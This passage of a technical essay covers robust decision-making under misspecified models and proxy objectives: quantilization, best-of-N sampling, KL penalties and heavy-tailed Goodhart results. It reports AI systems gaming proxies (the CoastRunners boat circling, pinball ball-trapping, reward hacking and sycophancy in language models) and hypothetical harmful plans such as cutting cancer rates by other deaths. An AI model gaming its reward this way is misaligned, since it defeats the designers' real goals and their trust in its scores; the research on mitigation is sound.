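Suppose a scan produces a set that contains only minor conditions, with α = 5%. Sending the patient home loses at most 2 if the patient's condition is in the set, but 100 if it is a serious condition outside the set. A further test loses 4 in every case. Under the max-min rule, the patient goes home. Under Wang and Dobriban's rule, going home scores 2 + 0.05 × 98 = 6.9, which is worse than 4, so the patient gets the test. If α were 2%, the score would be 3.96, and the patient would go home under both rules. Their algorithm also accounts for this loss when constructing the sets. In their experiments it made fewer critical mistakes than the max-min rule, especially where outcomes outside the set led to large losses.

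### Concern that grows as models fail

An agent with a fixed radius or penalty doesn't adjust its caution when evidence suggests that its model is failing. Lanzani studies an agent that has several models, updates their weights by Bayes' rule, and applies Hansen and Sargent's penalty λ around each one. The agent's concern about misspecification, 1/λ, depends on past observations. It equals the average log-likelihood ratio divided by a constant *c*. The average ratio measures how much worse the agent's best model fits the data, per observation, than the best unrestricted alternative does.

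In Lanzani's example, an agent can bet on heads or tails, winning or losing 1, or stay out. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent's only models are a 90% and a 40% chance of heads. The 40% model fits better, so an ordinary Bayesian comes to believe it, bets on tails, and loses 0.2 a round on average. Under Lanzani's rule, the concern settles at about 0.081/*c*, where 0.081 is the divergence between the true coin and the 40% model. By the penalty formula, the agent stays out once its concern exceeds ln 1.5, which happens if *c* is below 0.2. Staying out avoids the losses but also gives up the average gain of 0.2 a round from betting on heads. The agent would make that bet if it believed the 90% model, but it has come to believe the 40% model.

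Lanzani wants an agent to earn, on average, at least roughly what it could guarantee against every outcome, and to have little regret when one of its models is nearly right. The rule has both properties for a suitable *c*. A concern that is always far more or far less sensitive to misfit lacks at least one of them in some problems. The result assumes that a single model fits best whatever the agent does, which excludes most bandit problems.

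An agent that is too lenient about misfit eventually trusts its closest model completely, while one that is too demanding eventually guards against every distribution its models don't rule out. If the behaviour of Lanzani's agent settles, the agent keeps a moderate concern about misfit that matches how badly its best model fits.

The agent's behaviour may never settle. Lanzani describes a central bank that follows a cautious policy, sees its models predict well, and becomes confident enough to try a more aggressive one. The models then predict badly and the bank returns to caution. To end such cycles, Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, propose a second penalty on Nature for complicated worst cases, proportional to the Shannon entropy of the worst-case distribution. Nature therefore prefers simple distributions that concentrate on a few bad outcomes. A safe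 act has the same payoff in every state, so no such distribution makes it look worse, and the penalty makes it more attractive relative to risky acts.

In their example, a risky act pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, and a safe act pays 0.4. The worst-case chance of success is 0.462 without the new charge and 0.437 with a charge of 0.4 per nat. They say that a large enough charge makes the safe act preferable, but with these numbers their formula never reverses the ranking. The risky act's advantage is 0.184 without the charge, 0.182 at 0.4, and 0.111 however high the charge goes. Their theorem that cycles disappear assumes that, wherever the risky act looks at least as good, the safe act's worst case has more entropy than the risky act's by a fixed margin. Ending the cycles raises long-run payoffs when the safe act is in fact better, so the proposal depends on some knowledge of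 which act to favor under uncertainty.

### Robots with a biased model

*Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making* tests a KL ball on robots. Its method, DR-FREE, gives each state-action pair its own ball around the trained model. The agent minimizes free energy, which is its expected cost plus the KL divergence of its behaviour from a "generative model" that can encode the goal. Nature maximizes this quantity within each ball, which again reduces to choosing one number. The agent then picks actions at random, with higher probability for those with a low worst-case cost. Because of the divergence term, Nature's payoff is not an average loss, so Grünwald and Dawid's theorem does not apply directly.

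In the main experiments, small wheeled rovers had to cross a 3-by-2-metre arena to a goal without hitting obstacles. The researchers deliberately biased the model's training data by adding 10% of the rover's current position to each recorded next position. In simulation, DR-FREE reached the goal in every run, at every stage of training. An agent that minimized free energy under the same model, but without a ball around it, crashed unless the direct path was clear. When the researchers supplied the true model, the rover succeeded even with a radius of zero, which supports their view that the wrong model caused the crashes. DR-FREE also worked on a physical rover, where computation took about 0.22 seconds.

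They also compared DR-FREE with MaxDiff, a method related to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. MaxDiff succeeded in every run under its best settings, but in at most half of the 12 starting positions when it planned only two steps ahead. DR-FREE succeeded consistently using a generative model built with that two-step setting, which shows that a ball can make up for a short planning horizon.

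A second test used a simulated four-legged robot, the MuJoCo Ant, which had to move forward without falling over. Each method had 30 runs of up to 1,000 steps.

| Method | Runs that ended early in failure |
|---|---|
| DR-FREE | 0% |
| Same method with a radius of zero | 6% |
| MaxDiff | 20% |
| NN-MPPI, a planner that samples possible futures | 23% |

DR-FREE also had the highest average reward. The second row is the fairest comparison because only the radius differs. In that comparison, the ball prevented failures in about two of 30 runs.

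The researchers chose the radii by hand. For the rovers, the radius was small near the goal and larger far from it, up to a limit of 100 nats. Since DR-FREE avoids actions with large radii, this choice steers the rover towards the goal and may explain some of the method's success. When the researchers increased the radius by 50%, a rover beside an obstacle drove straight into it. The radii made the model seem most reliable at the goal, and avoiding model error now outweighed avoiding the obstacle. The researchers list estimating the radius as future work.

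### When the ball is too large

At a KL radius of 2.303, the ball in the bold-and-safe example contains every chance of a fault from zero to certainty, so the agent's model no longer affects its choice. A much smaller radius can cause trouble when disasters are rare. A radius of 0.092 raises a 10% chance only to 25%, but it raises a one-in-a-million chance to about 1.1%. An act with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 then has a worst expected loss of about 11, and the agent would rather lose 2.5 for certain. The chi-squared ball of radius 0.25 gives the bold act the same worst case but raises the one-in-a-million chance only to 0.05%. The worst expected loss is then 0.5, so the agent accepts the gamble.

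*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports a similar dependence on the shape of the set. In one of its examples, a solution that was robust for one kind of set was more fragile under a modified chi-squared set than the ordinary, unprotected solution. The paper recommends plotting expected performance against sensitivity to model error for a range of radii, then choosing the radius from the curve. The curve also shows when even a little robustness would greatly reduce expected performance.

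*Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026), a study of military planning, found a useful middle range for the radius. A radius below 0.2 left the ranking of plans unchanged. A radius between 0.3 and 0.5 improved robustness by 18 percentage points and raised cost by 2–7%. Above 0.5, each further gain in robustness cost much more. These figures depend on the study's distance measure and scenarios, so another agent would have to work out the trade-off between robustness and cost for itself.

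Another remedy is to change which models the ball contains. Exact Wasserstein problems are often hard to solve, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) argues that the usual simplifications admit many distributions that don't fit the reference data, which makes the solutions too cautious. It proposes building the set from distributions that a generative model can produce, so that the worst case is realistic. Such a set need not be convex, because a model that can produce two distributions may be unable to produce their mixture. The agent can still minimize its worst-case loss over the set, but the act that is best under the maximum-entropy model may no longer be the robust one.

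## An agent whose stated goal may be wrong: quantilization

An agent can also be unsure of its objective. Designers often can't write down everything they want, so they give the agent a proxy that only approximates the real objective. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It got its highest score by circling endlessly to hit the same boost and never finished the race.

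The harder an agent searches for acts with a high proxy value, the more likely it is to find acts that the proxy overrates. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent that searches less hard. It starts from a base distribution over acts that people trust to be fairly harmless, such as the acts a human would be likely to take. It then picks at random from the acts in that distribution that the proxy ranks highest.

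### The rule and its bound

Write B(*a*) for the probability of an act under the base distribution and U(*a*) for its proxy value, where higher is better. For a fraction *q*, a *q*-quantilizer does the following:

1. It ranks the acts by U.
2. It goes down the list until the acts it has passed have a total base probability of *q*. If the last act would overshoot, it counts only the part that fits.
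3. It picks one of these acts at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The probability Q(*a*) that the agent chooses an act *a* is therefore B(*a*)/*q* near the top of the list and at most B(*a*)/*q* elsewhere. With *q* = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it comes to choose the highest-ranked act that has nonzero base probability.

Suppose the true utility of an act is U(*a*) − *c*(*a*), where *c*(*a*) is a hidden cost that is never negative. The agent doesn't know which acts carry the cost. It knows only that the cost averages *k* under the base distribution. Then

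Σ Q(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (B(*a*)/*q*) *c*(*a*) = *k*/*q*.

An agent that samples from the top 10% of acts therefore has an average hidden cost at most ten times that of the base distribution. For the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to reduce cancer rates. The system could do this by making more people die of something else first. If this plan has very low probability under the base distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, however high its proxy score.

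### Why no other strategy guarantees more

For any strategy S, let *a* be the act whose probability S raises by the largest factor, *t* = S(*a*)/B(*a*). Nature can put the entire hidden cost on *a*, making it *k*/B(*a*) there. This cost averages *k* under the base distribution B, but S(*a*) × *k*/B(*a*) = *tk* under S. The guarantee of S is therefore its average proxy value minus *tk*.

Suppose the agent may not raise any act's probability by more than a factor of *t*. To get the highest average proxy value, it should multiply the probabilities of the acts with the highest proxy values by *t*, starting from the top, until it has no probability left to assign. This strategy is the quantilizer with *q* = 1/*t*. For every strategy, some quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good.

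If S gives positive probability to an act that the base distribution excludes, S has no guarantee, because a hidden cost on that act doesn't add to the base average and so can be arbitrarily large.

In this invented example, the proxy value is 100 for 1% of acts, 10 for 9% and 1 for the remaining 90%, weighted by base probability. The hidden cost averages *k* = 0.99.

| Strategy | Average proxy value | Largest average hidden cost | Guarantee |
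|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose one top act, of base probability 0.001 | 100 | 990 | −890 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 19 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Imitation, *q* = 1 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1.81 |

No other *q* gives a higher guarantee than *q* = 0.1. The guarantee equals the total of B(*a*)U(*a*) over the included acts, minus *k*, all divided by *q*. Including another act therefore raises the guarantee when its proxy value exceeds the current guarantee. Here that is true of the acts worth 10 but not of those worth 1.

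The best *q* is sensitive to *k*. Below *k* = 0.9 the agent should use the top 1% of acts, and above 1.8 it should imitate. An agent that believed *k* was 0.5 would use the top 1% and count on getting at least 50, but if *k* were really 1.5, that strategy would guarantee only −50. Once *k* exceeds 2.8, even imitation has a negative guarantee, so the agent should do nothing if that option is available and has a value of zero.

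### The hidden cost with the greatest entropy

The general theorem linking worst-case loss to maximum entropy applies here if we treat the act that carries the cost as the unknown state. Each state assigns the whole cost to a single act, and a distribution over states spreads the expected cost across acts. The theorem's conditions hold when there are finitely many acts and each has positive base probability.

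If the agent knew the expected cost of every act, it would choose the act with the highest U(*a*) − *c*(*a*). The generalized entropy is the negative of that value, so Nature maximizes entropy by making the best remaining act as poor as it can. To ensure that no act is worth more than some threshold M, Nature has to cut every proxy value above M down to M. Cutting any further, or cutting other acts, would waste part of the cost. The lowest M that Nature can afford is the one at which the average excess over M equals *k*:

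0.01 × (100 − M) + 0.09 × (10 − M) = 0.99, so M = 9.1.

This is the best quantilizer's guarantee, as the theorem requires. The hidden cost is 90.9 for each act rated 100, 0.9 for each act rated 10, and zero for the rest.

All the acts in the top 10% are now worth 9.1, so any one of them is a Bayes act. But an agent that always chose the same one could get −890 if the cost were distributed differently. As with the coin of unknown bias, the acts tie under the maximum-entropy model, and the agent is safe only if it randomizes among them in the right proportions.

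I. J. Good's test is to check whether this hidden cost is believable. Under it, the proxy is accurate up to 9.1 and worthless above that, and 92% of the cost falls on the top 1% of acts. Someone with good reason to think that acts rated 100 really are much better than acts rated 10 should find the 0.1-quantilizer too cautious.

### When the proxy may be too low as well as too high

Taylor's bound assumes that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey drops this assumption in what he calls a robust reward problem. The true utility is U(*a*) + I(*a*), where I is an unknown "implicit reward" that may be positive or negative. The designers' demonstrations supply the base distribution, and the demonstrations are adequate if I averages at least −*k* over them. The idea is that designers may leave something out of the stated goal as long as they usually get it right in their demonstrations.

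The best strategy then depends on the limits on I. The last column applies Carey's theorems to the 100/10/1 example.

| Possible values of I | Strategy with the best guarantee | Best guarantee in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | A quantilizer | 9.1 |
| Never above 0.5 | A quantilizer | 4.6 |
| Never below −50, with no upper limit | Either optimizing the proxy or imitating | 50, by optimizing |
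| No limits | Imitation | 1.81 |

Hidden benefits hurt the quantilizer because Nature can put them on acts the quantilizer neglects. There they offset costs in the base average, so Nature can put larger costs on the acts the quantilizer favours. If a hidden benefit can be as large as *b*, the guarantee falls by (1/*q* − 1)*b*, which is 9*b* for the top 10%. In the example, imitation becomes the best strategy once *b* exceeds 0.81.

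In the third row, no act can be more than 50 worse than its proxy value, so choosing a top act guarantees 50. The 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 19 − 50 = −31, because Nature can put a loss of 50 on every act the quantilizer might choose and compensating benefits on the other 90%. Quantilizing is useful when mistakes can lose much more than any possible gain in proxy value.

Any departure from imitation makes some act more likely and another less likely. If losses and gains have no limits, the first act could carry an enormous loss and the second an offsetting gain, so only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. This case is hard to dismiss for open-ended tasks, where ordinary acts can have large, unpredictable consequences in both directions. A quantilizer might keep the bad consequences and lose the good ones that used to balance them. MIRI lists such situations among the method's weaknesses.

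### Tests in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in modified versions of three standard environments. To build them, he ranked human demonstrations by the proxy and trained a neural network to copy the top fraction. He compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

| Environment | Demonstrations | Proxy | Real goal | What the optimizer did |
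|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

In all three environments, the optimizer had a high proxy value but a low true reward, and the quantilizers did better. In Hopper, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also substantially outperformed the imitator, but larger values of *q* made little difference. In the other two environments, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

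These results don't follow the theory closely. Quantilizing had a useful guarantee only in Video Pinball, because only there did the implicit reward have an upper limit. Carey notes that the quantilizers saw only samples from the base distribution and that the networks copied them imperfectly. The amount of data may also have mattered, since the top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 runs in Hopper but only about four in Video Pinball.

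### Choosing the best of several samples

More recent experiments mostly concern best-of-N sampling, a close relative of quantilization that developers commonly use with language models. The model generates N answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. An answer can be returned only if it is among the N samples, so its probability is at most N times its base probability. The hidden cost therefore averages at most N*k*, the same bound as for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/N.

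Best-of-N is less efficient than the quantilizer because it sometimes draws no good candidate. In the 100/10/1 example, best-of-10 guarantees 6.0 and best-of-25, the best choice of N, guarantees about 7.4, while the quantilizer guarantees 9.1.

Raising N can backfire, as lowering *q* can. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "hacking threshold" beyond which stronger selection lowers the true reward. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same mechanism in models that control robots. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too high.

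*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes a limit on the proxy's average squared error under the base distribution. This restricts extreme errors more than a limit on the average error does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if the root-mean-square error is ε, the average error under a *q*-quantilizer is at most ε/√*q*, whether the proxy is too high or too low.

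The two assumptions can lead to opposite strategies. Suppose someone says that the proxy in the 100/10/1 example is typically off by 5. If 5 is the average hidden cost, the agent should imitate, though even that guarantees only −2.2. If 5 is the root-mean-square error, the proxy can exceed the true value of the top 1% of acts by at most 5/√0.01 = 50 on average, so choosing among them guarantees 100 − 50 = 50. A limit on squared errors also rules out the errors of unlimited size behind Carey's result, which says that only imitation is safe when errors can go both ways.

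Under this assumption, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N eventually gets worse as N grows, and they propose a sampling method with the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every act above its threshold by the same factor, whereas their method uses a factor proportional to how far the act's score exceeds the threshold. A separate parameter controls the amount of caution. On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the new method's accuracy did not fall.

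*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tried another form of pessimism, which subtracts a penalty for unfamiliar answers from the reward model's score. With N samples from a small language model (N up to 512), combining the score with a fairly heavy penalty worked better for most values of N than using either alone.

For agents that act over time, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward could be any reward with a given correlation with the proxy under a reference policy. They derive the exact worst such reward for each policy and train the policy against it. They tested the method on simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering game, and a language model. The trained policies had better worst-case returns than those from an earlier method that penalizes departures from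 the reference policy, and their true reward was competitive.

The advantage in worst-case returns is partly built in, because the method optimizes them during training and Liu and colleagues also chose the assumed correlation to maximize them. They acknowledge that a broad set of rewards can make the agent too cautious. To prevent this, they allow only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and commuting time. This version lost some of its advantage when the real reward depended on other features.

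### Where the base distribution and its average cost come from

All of these bounds rely on a base distribution that rarely does harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows, in a calculation with a handful of possible outputs, that best-of-N made the true reward worse from the start when the proxy's largest error was on an output that the base distribution already produced often. A quantilizer's bound still holds in such a case, but *k* is so large that the bound guarantees little.

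The agent also needs to know *k*, which is hard to estimate by sampling from the base distribution. In the 100/10/1 example, the worst case for an agent that always chooses one act is a cost of 990 on an act that has probability 0.001 under that distribution. Someone who sampled 100 acts would miss that act 90% of the time and might conclude that *k* was zero.

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study this difficulty for language models trained against an automated judge. They assume that experts can check a limited number of outputs and correct the judge before training begins. Their method, envelope sampling, draws those outputs from a distribution that covers the outputs, including rare ones, of the models that training might produce.

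Using envelope samples can greatly reduce the number of expert labels needed. Suppose the judge overrates 100 equally likely bad outputs, which together make up 0.1% of what the original model produces. By their theorems, at 95% confidence, about 1,500 labels on envelope samples correct all of these errors, whereas even 71,000 labels on ordinary outputs can leave enough for heavy training to exploit. In tests on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge on envelope samples reduced the problem, while correcting it on ordinary outputs left the problem in place.

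The base distribution is also hard to choose. If it comes from a very accurate model of one person, it may give nearly all its probability to the single act that person would take, leaving the agent almost nothing to select from. A broader distribution gives the agent more choice but may include things nobody would do, such as handing the task to another system that maximizes the proxy. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if the base distribution makes it rare enough. Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, pointed out that such handoffs may stop being rare once the tools for building these systems are widely available.

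### Many steps

The bound weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step of a long task separately. Suppose the agent plays a series of independent games. In each game it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its proxy value. The base distribution is uniform. If the agent picks from the top eighth in every game, it averages 0.94 per game. But after two games, a particular pair of choices may be 8 × 8 = 64 times likelier than under the base distribution. After 100 games the factor is 8^100, or about 2 × 10^90, and the bound on hidden cost is useless.

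The agent can keep the factor at 8 by ranking complete plans and sampling from the top eighth. But it then gives up most of the gain when there are many games. It averages 0.83 per game with two games but only about 0.55 with 100, compared with 0.5 from imitating.

If the hidden cost is a sum of separate costs, one for each game, the agent can safely quantilize every game, because each game then has at most eight times its usual cost, and so does the total. Taylor warned that assuming costs add up this way can be dangerous. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share every minute, each with probability one half under the base distribution, while another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and eventually runs the record as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as usual, but the sequence of trades could encode any program, including a harmful one.

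Vanessa Kosoy proposed a version for Markov decision processes that lies between these extremes. The hidden cost may depend on the state the agent is in, but not on the rest of its history. What matters then is how often the agent visits each state, compared with a base policy. If the hidden cost averages *k* under the base policy, the agent maximizes

average proxy reward − *k* × the largest ratio, over all states, of its own visits to the base policy's visits.

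The reason is the same as for a single choice. Kosoy (2018) explains in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* that Nature's basic strategies each put the entire penalty on one state, and the worst of them puts it on the state whose share of visits the agent has raised by the largest factor. Kosoy proved that if rewards are discounted by a constant factor at each step, an optimal policy can depend only on the current state, although it may have to randomize. A computer can find an exact policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

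This avoids multiplying the factors for every step, so an agent that must make hundreds of ordinary choices can still improve on the base policy. It can stop the trading program only if the description of the state includes the recorded file. A file containing the harmful program is almost impossible under the base policy, so the penalty for producing it is then enormous.

Kosoy's algorithm also requires knowledge of how the environment works. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied quantilization to agents learning from rewards that may be wrong, but left open how such an agent could adjust its threshold as it gains experience.

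### An adversary or a prior

A Bayesian would handle a doubtful objective by assigning probabilities to the possible utility functions and maximizing the average. Demski argued that the designers would then have to specify the probabilities correctly, and that an agent that optimizes hard using slightly wrong probabilities may fail just as badly as one with a slightly wrong goal. He preferred to imagine an adversary with limited power to deceive the agent about its utility function. The adversary might make one terrible act look excellent or many good acts look a little worse than they are. He argued that an agent that randomizes somewhat, as a quantilizer does, has solid guarantees against such an adversary.

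In the 100/10/1 example, suppose a Bayesian expects every act to have the same hidden cost of 0.99. The Bayesian picks any act rated 100, expects a true value of 99.01, and has no reason to randomize. If the cost is concentrated on the chosen act, the true value is −890. A prior that assigned higher expected costs to acts with higher proxy values could lead to a better choice, but the designers would have to think of it.

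One reader replied that describing the right class of adversaries is probably not much easier than describing the right class of utility functions. The example supports this, because the guarantee of 9.1 needs a base distribution, a value for *k* and the assumption that the proxy never underrates an act by much, and small changes to any of these can change the best strategy. Demski conceded that a quantilizer has a setting for how hard to optimize but no clear guidance on how to choose it. If results keep improving as *q* falls, the agent may see no reason to stop before it reaches the acts that the proxy badly overrates.

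Choosing a prior, however, requires an opinion about the harm done by acts that nobody has tried, while *k* concerns the harm done by acts that people already take. For a familiar task with long records, such as routine maintenance, designers may be able to defend an upper limit on *k* even if they don't know which unusual acts are dangerous. For a new task, or one where the worst harms are too rare to appear in the records, they would have to guess *k*, much as the Bayesian guesses the prior.

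## Policies kept close to a baseline by an entropy penalty

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each act can become than it is under a baseline distribution. Developers of reinforcement-learning systems more often use a gentler method that lets the agent choose any distribution over acts but penalizes departures from the baseline.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the best-known use of such a penalty, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to score well on the reward model. A KL penalty keeps its answers close to those of the original model, where the reward model is most reliable. Without the penalty, the language model can end up giving a narrow range of answers that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes.

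Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning instead gives the agent a bonus for the Shannon entropy of its policy. With *n* possible acts, the KL divergence of a policy from the uniform distribution is log *n* minus the policy's entropy. Apart from a constant, the bonus is therefore a KL penalty with a uniform baseline.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Write B for the base distribution, U for the proxy and π for the agent's policy. The agent maximizes

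E_π[U] − (1/β) KL(π‖B),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Let Z be the average of e^(βU) under B, and define the tilted policy

P_β(*a*) = B(*a*) e^(βU(*a*)) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives U(*a*) = (1/β) log(P_β(*a*)/B(*a*)) + (1/β) log Z. Averaging this over π and subtracting the penalty gives

E_π[U] − (1/β) KL(π‖B) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π‖P_β).

The last divergence is zero when π = P_β and positive otherwise, so the tilted policy is the unique best choice. The algebra is the same as for the worst model in a KL ball, except that here the agent tilts its own behaviour towards high proxy values instead of Nature tilting the model of the world towards high losses.

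In the earlier 100/10/1 example, the proxy value was 100 for 1% of acts, 10 for 9% and 1 for the other 90%. With β = 0.1, the tilted policy gives about 99.4% of its probability to the top 1%. Its average proxy value is 99.5, and its score after the penalty is (1/β) log Z = 54.0. (These figures, and the later ones for this example, come from applying the formulas to invented numbers, not from an experiment.)

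### The worst-case problem behind the penalty

The identity above holds for any function of the acts, so it also holds for a hidden cost *c*. Since the last divergence cannot be negative,

(1/β) KL(π‖B) ≥ E_π[*c*] − (1/β) log E_B[e^(β*c*)],

with equality when *c*(*a*) = (1/β) log(π(*a*)/B(*a*)). The KL penalty is therefore exactly what Nature can gain in a game where it may add any hidden cost but must pay a price of (1/β) log E_B[e^(β*c*)] for it. The average inside the logarithm is called an exponential moment. An agent that maximizes its penalized score is preparing for this opponent, and its true average value is at least its score minus the price of the actual cost.

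The price depends heavily on how concentrated the cost is. All three costs below average 0.99 under the base distribution.

| Hidden cost | Price at β = 0.1 | Guaranteed value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on every act | 0.99 | 53.0 | 98.5 |
| 99 on every act in the top 1% | 53.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 990 on one top act of base probability 0.001 | 921 | −867 | 1.0 |

The exponential moment stays small only if large costs are extremely rare (the cost distribution has light tails). A quantilizer's guarantee needs only a limit on the average cost. The tilted policy has a similar guarantee, because it makes no act more than 99.4 times as likely as it is under the baseline. With an average cost of *k* = 0.99, the guaranteed value is 99.5 − 0.99 × 99.4, or about 1.

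Changing β barely improves the guarantee, which peaks at about 1.9 when β is roughly 0.022. The best quantilizer guarantees 9.1. It does better because it raises the probability of the acts rated 10 and 100 by the same factor, while an exponential tilt always favours those rated 100, where Nature can do most harm.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) unified several earlier results of this kind. In its version, Nature chooses from a fixed set of costs c, those for which e^(β*c) averages at most 1 under the base distribution. In the example, the worst cost in this set subtracts 46 from the acts rated 100 and adds 44 to those rated 10 and 53 to those rated 1, so every act is worth 54.0. This cost also has the greatest generalized entropy in the set, because every other cost in the set leaves some act worth more than 54.0. As with the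 quantilizer, all acts tie against the worst cost, but only the tilted policy is robust.

I. J. Good's test gives a poor result here, because someone who uses human behaviour as the baseline would have to believe that the proxy underrates 99% of ordinary acts by about 50. The guarantee of 54.0 should not reassure anyone who doubts this. Under the more believable cost in the table's second row, the agent gets only 1.0.

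*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) had already connected penalties of this kind with protection against changed rewards. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) worked in the other direction, deriving the matching penalty from a set of possible rewards. Almost any sensible penalty corresponds to some worst-case problem, so the correspondence alone is a weak argument for using one. The designer has to ask whether the costs in that problem resemble the proxy's likely errors.

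### Two entropies that are easy to confuse

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning increases the entropy of the agent's behaviour, while in Grünwald and Dawid's theorem Nature increases the generalized entropy of the model. The two can lead to different policies. For the farmer whose chance of drought lay between 0.2 and 0.5, the robust act was to plant beans with certainty, a policy with zero entropy. An entropy bonus would make the farmer sometimes plant maize or millet, and any such mixture has a worst expected loss above 4.

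Randomizing helps in the hidden-cost game because Nature can target individual acts. It couldn't target the farmer's beans, since the weather affects them equally in either season.

### Which changes maximum-entropy policies withstand

Eysenbach and Levine proved that the maximum-entropy objective equals the lowest expected reward over a certain set of reward functions. Oddly, that set can exclude the reward function the agent trained on, a limitation they state themselves. Suppose the arms of a two-armed bandit give rewards of 2 and 1, and the entropy bonus has a weight of 1. The agent pulls the better arm 73% of the time and gets an average reward of 1.73, but the entropy bonus raises its objective to 2.31. If 2.31 is the lowest expected reward over the set, the set can't contain the training reward function, under which the agent averages only 1.73.

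Brekelmans and colleagues remove the oddity by using KL divergence from a uniform policy instead of entropy. This subtracts log 2 from the objective, leaving 1.62, and the new set of rewards includes the training reward. The change affects only the guarantee, not how the agent behaves. They also show that a stronger penalty protects against larger changes in reward but guarantees a lower value.

Eysenbach and Levine's main theorem concerns changes in how the environment responds to actions. It requires positive rewards and a more pessimistic training objective, which replaces each reward with its logarithm divided by the number of steps and adds the entropy of the next state. Maximizing this objective, together with the policy's entropy, raises a lower bound on performance across a set of altered environments. The alterations can be large in a few states or small in many, but their total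 size is limited. This limit is at least as large as the policy's entropy, so more random policies withstand larger changes.

The theorem is hard to apply unless the environment is equally noisy everywhere, because the entropy of the next state is otherwise hard to calculate. Eysenbach and Levine also warn that their set differs from the KL balls used elsewhere in robust control, and that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust over those balls.

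In their experiments, they trained a simulated robot to put a peg in a hole, then moved the hole to the worst position within a given distance. Ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 or 2 cm only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and at larger distances neither did. When they knocked a puck aside partway through a pushing task, only the policy trained with the largest entropy bonus handled the bigger shifts.

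The maximum-entropy policies had learned several routes to the goal, so some routes still worked after the environment changed. Having several routes helps if a failed attempt does little harm. Where one wrong move is disastrous, extra randomness is dangerous unless the training reward already penalizes that move. In a navigation task with penalized regions, the maximum-entropy policy learned to randomize less near those regions, while an ordinary policy with added noise entered them.

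### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential. The exponential moment is then infinite for every β, and the KL penalty's guarantee no longer holds. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy has heavy tails under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy value and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If the true utility has light tails, such policies are on average no more useful than the base policy, so training can fail even with the KL penalty.

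The proof constructs a new policy by raising the probability of scoring above a very high value *t* to a constant divided by *t*. For example, if the base policy exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*² and the new policy does so with probability 10/*t*, the average score rises by at least 10.

| Score *t* | Probability under the base policy | Probability under the new policy | KL divergence in nats |
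|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

The divergence shrinks towards zero as the scores become more extreme. If the base probability were e^(−*t*) instead, the divergence would stay near 10 nats no matter how large *t* was.

If the error is independent of the true utility and both have light tails, relaxing the penalty lets the true utility grow without limit, provided utility has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. They also study an agent that samples from the base policy but keeps only results with a proxy value above some threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of utility and has sufficiently heavy tails, raising the threshold brings the average utility back to that of the base policy. A quantilizer is therefore no better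 at finding good acts under these conditions, although its limit on average harm still holds.

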